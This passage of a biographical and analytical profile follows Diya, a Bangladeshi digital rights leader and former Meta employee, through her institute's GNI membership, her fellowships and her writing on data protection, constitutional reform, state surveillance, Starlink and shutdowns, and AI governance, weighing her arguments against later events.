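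Its complaint that Meta had failed to substantiate the link to the party is harder to dismiss, because outsiders cannot inspect the account data behind such findings. Later evidence about a different network makes a pro-government operation more believable. Dismislab, a Bangladeshi fact-checking group, found accounts that had posted 21,221 political comments, mostly against the Awami League's opponents. Only 474 of the comments were unique. The Daily Star reported that one profile had made 138 comments in about six months. This supports the view that someone was running fake accounts on the party's behalf, but it does not support Meta's claim about who ran the accounts it removed.

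### Joining the Global Network Initiative

TGI joined GNI on 11 July 2024, one month after publishing its criticism of how Meta handled abuse of women. Companies that join GNI commit to its principles on free expression and privacy, and independent assessors periodically review how the companies apply them. Civil society members take part in GNI's policy work and its discussions with companies, and some hold seats on its board, but they do not go through these reviews.

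Meta was already a member of GNI in 2022, when the alliance objected to Bangladesh's draft social media rules. By joining, TGI therefore entered the same alliance as a company that it criticises and that had employed its director. Diya said the institute wanted to work with other members "to foster safer, more open and inclusive digital ecosystems". Jason Pielemeier, GNI's executive director, thought TGI was a good fit because it already encouraged dialogue between civil society, companies and governments.

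Membership gives a small organisation regular contact with people at Meta who can act on its findings, which publishing a report does not guarantee. An institute that values this contact risks becoming more careful about what it publishes. Diya knew the company's policy work from the inside, so TGI probably needed the access less than most new members.

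## Fellowships, advisory roles and published arguments, 2024 to 2026

Alongside her work at TGI, Diya has held at least five outside appointments since 2024. The Freedom Online Coalition, an alliance of governments, announced her appointment itself, but the evidence for the last two in this table is weaker and comes mainly from a speaker biography that APrIGF published in 2024.

| Appointment | Dates | Status in 2026 |
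|---|---|---|
| Senior fellow, Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI) | Start unknown | Current in June |
| Visiting policy fellow, Oxford Internet Institute | Began by August 2024 | Probably over by August |
| Advisory Network, Freedom Online Coalition | From May 2024 | Current, until 2028 |
| Founding board director, US-Bangladesh Business Council | Held in 2024 | Probably over |
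| Term member, Council on Foreign Relations | Held in 2024 | Unclear |

The Org lists Diya as Senior Fellow in Global AI Governance at CIGI, a Canadian think tank, and the Oxford Internet Institute also lists her as a senior fellow. Neither source describes her duties. Think tank fellows often write and speak under an institution's name without working there full-time, so the title indicates her subject more reliably than her workload.

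According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Visitor Programme*, visiting policy fellows such as Diya are practitioners who come for two years and receive no salary. Those from civil society pay a fee of £12,500, which includes two nights' accommodation a term. Fellows can do much of the work remotely, but they need a faculty member as host and must contribute something, such as a seminar, a public report or help with a research project. It is unclear who paid Diya's fee. An article of 8 August 2024 already described her as a fellow, so a standard term would have ended by August 2026.

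The Freedom Online Coalition promotes human rights online, and its Advisory Network consists of about 30 people from civil society, companies, universities and the technical community. The coalition gave TGI a seat on the network in May 2024, with Diya as the institute's representative. According to Media Rights Agenda's *FOC Admits 6 New Members to 2024-2026 Advisory Network Cohort*, the network can respond to drafts from governments or raise subjects of its own, but its formal advice needs consensus. Any formal advice that Diya supports must therefore also be acceptable to the companies on the network, which now include Meta.

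The US-Bangladesh Business Council is part of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. The Org lists Diya's work for the Chamber among her past jobs, which suggests she has left the council's board. A seat there would also have suited a Meta executive better than the head of a nonprofit. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank and membership organisation, offers five-year term memberships to younger professionals. APrIGF also calls Diya an Asia 21 Leader, a member of the Asia Society's network of young leaders.

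### Privacy and the draft data law

On 28 January 2024, after Bangladesh's cabinet had approved a draft Personal Data Protection Act in principle, The Daily Star published Diya's *Don't the poor have a right to privacy?* She argued that the drafters had combined pieces of EU, Indian and Singaporean law and fitted them onto Bangladesh's existing institutions. In her view, the resulting draft did not account for local conditions and was unlikely to protect anyone's privacy.

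One of those conditions is that many people share a phone. Diya had met women in savings groups in southern Bangladesh, some of whom had their own phones while others shared one with a husband or parent, but almost all of them told her they wanted more privacy. They feared online abuse, and they feared that reporting it to the police would expose all their data. Diya preferred phones with several user profiles, like those on a computer, to campaigns telling families to stop sharing.

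She thought people could trust neither the state nor companies with their data. A government website had leaked the personal details of more than 500,000 citizens in 2023, and 174 organisations had access to the national identity server. A TGI study found that 89 percent of social media users in 19 countries did not understand platforms' privacy policies or features. A separate study of 23 popular women's health apps found that all allowed behavioural tracking and 87 percent shared data with third parties. Yet sections 33 and 34 of the draft, read together, seemed to hold government bodies to a lower standard of care than companies. Diya wanted the law to require simpler privacy policies with visual cues, and a complaints procedure that had deadlines and that people with few digital skills could use.

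Copying may not be the problem, though. The EU's data protection regulation already requires plain language and allows standardised icons, which is close to what Diya proposed, and it applies to most public authorities. The special treatment of the state has precedents in the other two models. India's act lets the government exempt its own agencies, and Singapore's does not cover public agencies. A more faithful copy of the European law would have met several of her complaints, at least on paper. Her point about weak local institutions still holds, since even a good law needs someone independent to enforce it.

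The article criticises social media companies at some length without mentioning that Diya had worked for one. Its author's note gives only her position at TGI.

The institute remained dissatisfied with the law as it developed. In October 2025 its head of research, Shahzeb Mahmood, published an article in The Daily Star headlined "New data laws put state power above people's privacy". It cites a TGI estimate that Bangladeshi agencies had spent at least $190 million on surveillance technology and spyware.

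### Reform after the uprising

During the student protests of 2024, the government cut off the internet nationwide on 18 July. It began to restore broadband on 23 July and mobile data on 28 July, then briefly cut access again on 5 August, the day Hasina fled. The Daily Star's list of Diya's articles includes none published during the blackout. Her first piece afterwards was about the constitution and did not mention the internet.

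That piece was The Daily Star's *Revolution to reform*, which Diya wrote with Mahmood and Rubayat Khan, co-founder of the citizens' platform Jagoree. It appeared on 8 August, the day Yunus's interim government took office. Bangladesh's constitution had once provided for neutral caretaker governments to run elections, but the Awami League removed that provision in 2011. The new government therefore had no obvious legal basis. If a court later ruled against it, the authors warned, the country could face another power vacuum before it had held an election. They considered several ways to reduce the risk:

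- Constitutional experts could review the court rulings on the old caretaker system.
- The president could issue an ordinance setting the government's term and powers, although the next parliament might overturn it.
- Voters could approve the government in a referendum, and the Supreme Court's Appellate Division could then ratify it on grounds of necessity under Article 106.

The interim government used part of the last option. In its July Declaration, quoted in The Diplomat's *It Was an Uprising, Not a Revolution, Says Bangladesh's July Declaration* (2025), it claimed a basis in Article 106 and a Supreme Court opinion. It held no referendum at that stage.

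Some people thought the search for a constitutional basis was irrelevant. Dawn's *Fulfilling uprising's aspirations before election in Bangladesh* called Yunus's administration a "circumstantial government", given its task by the leaders of the uprising. This is a more convincing explanation of why the public accepted the government than any reading of Article 106. But an uprising does not settle how long a government may stay or which of its decisions will last. The article argued that 90 or 120 days was too short to prepare an election, and set out the cases for one to two years and for the three to six years that some students wanted, without choosing between them. The election was held after 18 months.

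They were more definite about reform. The interim government should consult the public and agree on a framework for constitutional change, and the next elected government should ratify it as its first task. Their list included:

- abolishing Article 70, which restricts how members of parliament may vote
- considering a second chamber elected by proportional representation
- term limits for party and national leaders

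This plan was difficult because it relied on election winners to limit their own power. In February 2026 more than 60 percent of voters backed a reform package in a referendum held alongside the election. By April, Himal Southasian reported, protesters were accusing the new BNP government of failing to carry out the result. The home minister, Salahuddin Ahmed, reportedly called the order for implementing the reform charter illegal. He said the BNP had signed the charter to stop anyone using reform as a pretext to obstruct the election, according to IANS's *Bangladesh BNP distances itself from July National Charter-backed reform agenda* (2026).

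Diya and her co-authors foresaw that an elected government might challenge what the interim government had done, but they offered no solution. They wrote that although a referendum on the amendments might have been better than ratification by the next government, the constitution did not allow one. Bangladesh held a referendum anyway, but it has not yet been enough to secure the amendments.

### Surveillance and the monitoring centre

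By October 2024, civil society and industry groups were calling for the repeal of the Cyber Security Act and the dismantling of the National Telecommunications Monitoring Centre (NTMC), an intelligence agency under the home ministry that intercepted calls and blocked services. In *Beyond the Shadows*, published on 10 October, Diya shared their concerns but thought focusing on one law and one agency would miss most of the problem.

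She traced the system to the years after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when the United States and its allies saw Muslim-majority countries as possible havens for terrorists. In 2004 Bangladesh set up the Rapid Action Battalion, at first as a specialised counterterrorism unit, and in 2009 it passed an Anti-Terrorism Act. The NTMC came under the home ministry in 2013. American and British dispatches from 2005 to 2010 mention technical help for Bangladeshi law enforcement. At least 13 foreign suppliers later sold the country surveillance tools. About 70 percent of them originated in Israel.

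The legal basis is just as spread out. The constitution protects privacy subject to "reasonable restrictions" for national security and public order, but neither parliament nor the courts have defined those terms. Laws on criminal procedure, terrorism, money laundering and telecommunications each let agencies obtain data. Telecom companies must help with intelligence gathering or risk losing their licences. Agencies can also use the national identity database, which links biometric records to phone numbers and bank details. If parliament repealed the Cyber Security Act, the police could still use several other laws.

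Diya recommended rewriting the data protection law, reviewing spyware contracts, limiting how long agencies keep data, and having independent judges oversee interception. She accepted that police may sometimes need narrow, court-approved access to communications. She made no recommendation on the future of the NTMC.

A UN report went further, calling for the dissolution of both the NTMC and the Rapid Action Battalion, according to The Daily Star's *State must move away from excessive surveillance*. There is a good practical case for starting with the NTMC, which led the surveillance system and had the equipment. Closing it could have reduced the state's capacity quickly. Diya said the data protection bill had been in circulation for three years and was still inadequate.

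Later events give both sides some support. DigiBangla Tech's *Surveillance Study Suggests Two-Layer Transparency Model to Balance Security and Privacy* describes a proposal, from a committee appointed by the interim government, to abolish the NTMC and replace it with a more transparent system that would weigh security against privacy. But the government reportedly abandoned proposals to dissolve the agency and the surveillance architecture behind it, according to the Global Network Initiative's *GNI Statement on Digital Policy Reforms in Bangladesh*. Its ordinance created a new body, the Centre for Information Support, with broad surveillance powers and an oversight council chaired by the home secretary. GNI relied on limited press reports because the ordinance's text was not public. If those reports were right, Diya had good reason to worry about powers that outlast any one institution.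 The campaigners could reply that the government kept the powers because nobody had forced it to close the agency first.

The EU's asylum agency cites the article as evidence in *COI Query Response Q21 Bangladesh Surveillance of Protesters* (2025). Diya noted in the article that the Cyber Security Act let the police demand data from foreign providers, but she did not discuss how often companies such as Meta complied. Meta's disclosures to Bangladesh had risen sharply while she worked at the company.

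### Starlink and the next shutdown

Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's SpaceX, opened in Bangladesh in May 2025. The interim government promoted it as a way to connect poor and rural areas and as protection against another internet blackout. On 17 September, Diya and Dinah van der Geest of the free expression group ARTICLE 19 disputed both claims in *Debunking the Starlink paradox in Bangladesh*.

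Their more important argument is that a government could include Starlink in an internet shutdown. Bangladesh had experienced at least 17 shutdowns under the previous government. Starlink's signal comes from space, but the company needs a licence from the telecoms regulator and permission to use radio frequencies, and the government can withdraw either. The licence also reportedly requires Starlink to send its traffic through local gateways, where the state can block it as it blocks other traffic. The service was also going to rely on ground stations in Bangladesh.

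This dependence is partly a matter of law and company policy. Starlink's satellites can pass traffic to one another and send it to a ground station in another country. People in Iran have used smuggled terminals during shutdowns, although their government never licensed the service. Starlink could therefore keep Bangladeshis online against their government's wishes if it broke its licence terms. It would probably obey, because it has a ten-year licence and paying customers to lose, so van der Geest and Diya are right about the likely outcome, though not about what the technology allows.

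As barriers to access, they cited the price and the need for international payments in a country where just over 43 percent of people have a bank account. The Observer Research Foundation's *Starlink in Bangladesh* gives the price of the cheaper package as 4,200 taka a month, plus a one-time equipment charge of 47,000 taka. The first year therefore costs 97,400 taka, far more than most rural households can afford. A school, a clinic or a group of neighbours may still be able to afford it if the terms allow sharing. Zaman (2025), in *Can Starlink finally unlock remote work for Bangladesh?*, was hopeful that the service could help people who want to work outside the big cities, where connections are unreliable. It could be useful to them without reaching the poorest, but the government promised more than that.

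The article is weaker on competition. Van der Geest and Diya wrote that Starlink had a monopoly in the Brazilian Amazon because its equipment was in 96 percent of municipalities there. That figure shows how widely Starlink is used, but not its share of customers in any municipality. Their complaint about the government is better founded. The government had hurried the licence through and helped with the launch campaign, which left it poorly placed to regulate the company.

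They also warned that Bangladesh would lose control over part of its own network, citing Musk's decision to restrict coverage around Crimea in 2022. Musk has said that the service was never active there and that he refused a request to turn it on. In either version, one businessman decided whether a country at war had a connection. The warning is compatible with the claim that the Bangladeshi government keeps control, because both the government and the company can stop the service. Users have no say in either decision.

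### Views on artificial intelligence

Diya's job titles suggest a larger body of work on AI, but none of her four signed articles is about it. The note under the Starlink article only lists AI among her subjects at TGI. She discussed technology accountability in *Talos x TLG*, an episode of The Looking Glass, a podcast from the SAIS Review of International Affairs, a journal at Johns Hopkins University. She was introduced there as a senior fellow at CIGI. She has no well-documented position on how dangerous advanced AI might become or whether governments should restrict its development.

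TGI, the institute Diya runs, made a submission to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. She presumably agrees with it, but the summary in CADE's *Civil society submission urges UN AI dialogue to prioritise Global Majority governance* does not name her as an author. TGI argued that rich countries' priorities dominate the debate, and that policies from Latin America, Africa and Asia deserve attention in their own right, not as secondary versions of European or American ones. Diya had written something similar about the draft data law two years earlier.

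The submission describes risks that people already face: surveillance, poor conditions for gig and data workers, data extraction, and systems that leave out less widely used languages. Many countries in the Global Majority, TGI's other name for the Global South, use imported AI that nobody there can audit. TGI therefore proposed regional audit units and support for testing in many languages. It also wanted developers to disclose how they tested their systems and how often those systems failed, with separate figures by language and gender. For the UN process, it asked for regional consultations, interpretation, funding for grassroots groups, and a way to track whether governments kept their commitments.

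The disclosure rule is probably the most useful of these. An average failure rate can hide very poor results in Bengali, and TGI's own study of Facebook had shown how badly keyword filters handled that language. Audit units would be harder to set up because they would need skilled staff and access to the systems, and a company could refuse that access to a region where it earns little. A unit's independence would matter as much as its location, since governments in the region may also be among the worst offenders, and a unit that answered to a home ministry like Bangladesh's would be a poor check on AI surveillance.

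### Position in 2026

In June 2026 the Oxford Internet Institute's profile still described Diya as founder and executive director of TGI and a senior fellow at CIGI. Media Rights Agenda, a Nigerian group whose director also sits on the Freedom Online Coalition's Advisory Network, lists her, with the same TGI title, among the network's members for 2026 to 2028. The coalition has 41 member countries after the United States withdrew in February 2026, and Bangladesh is not a member.
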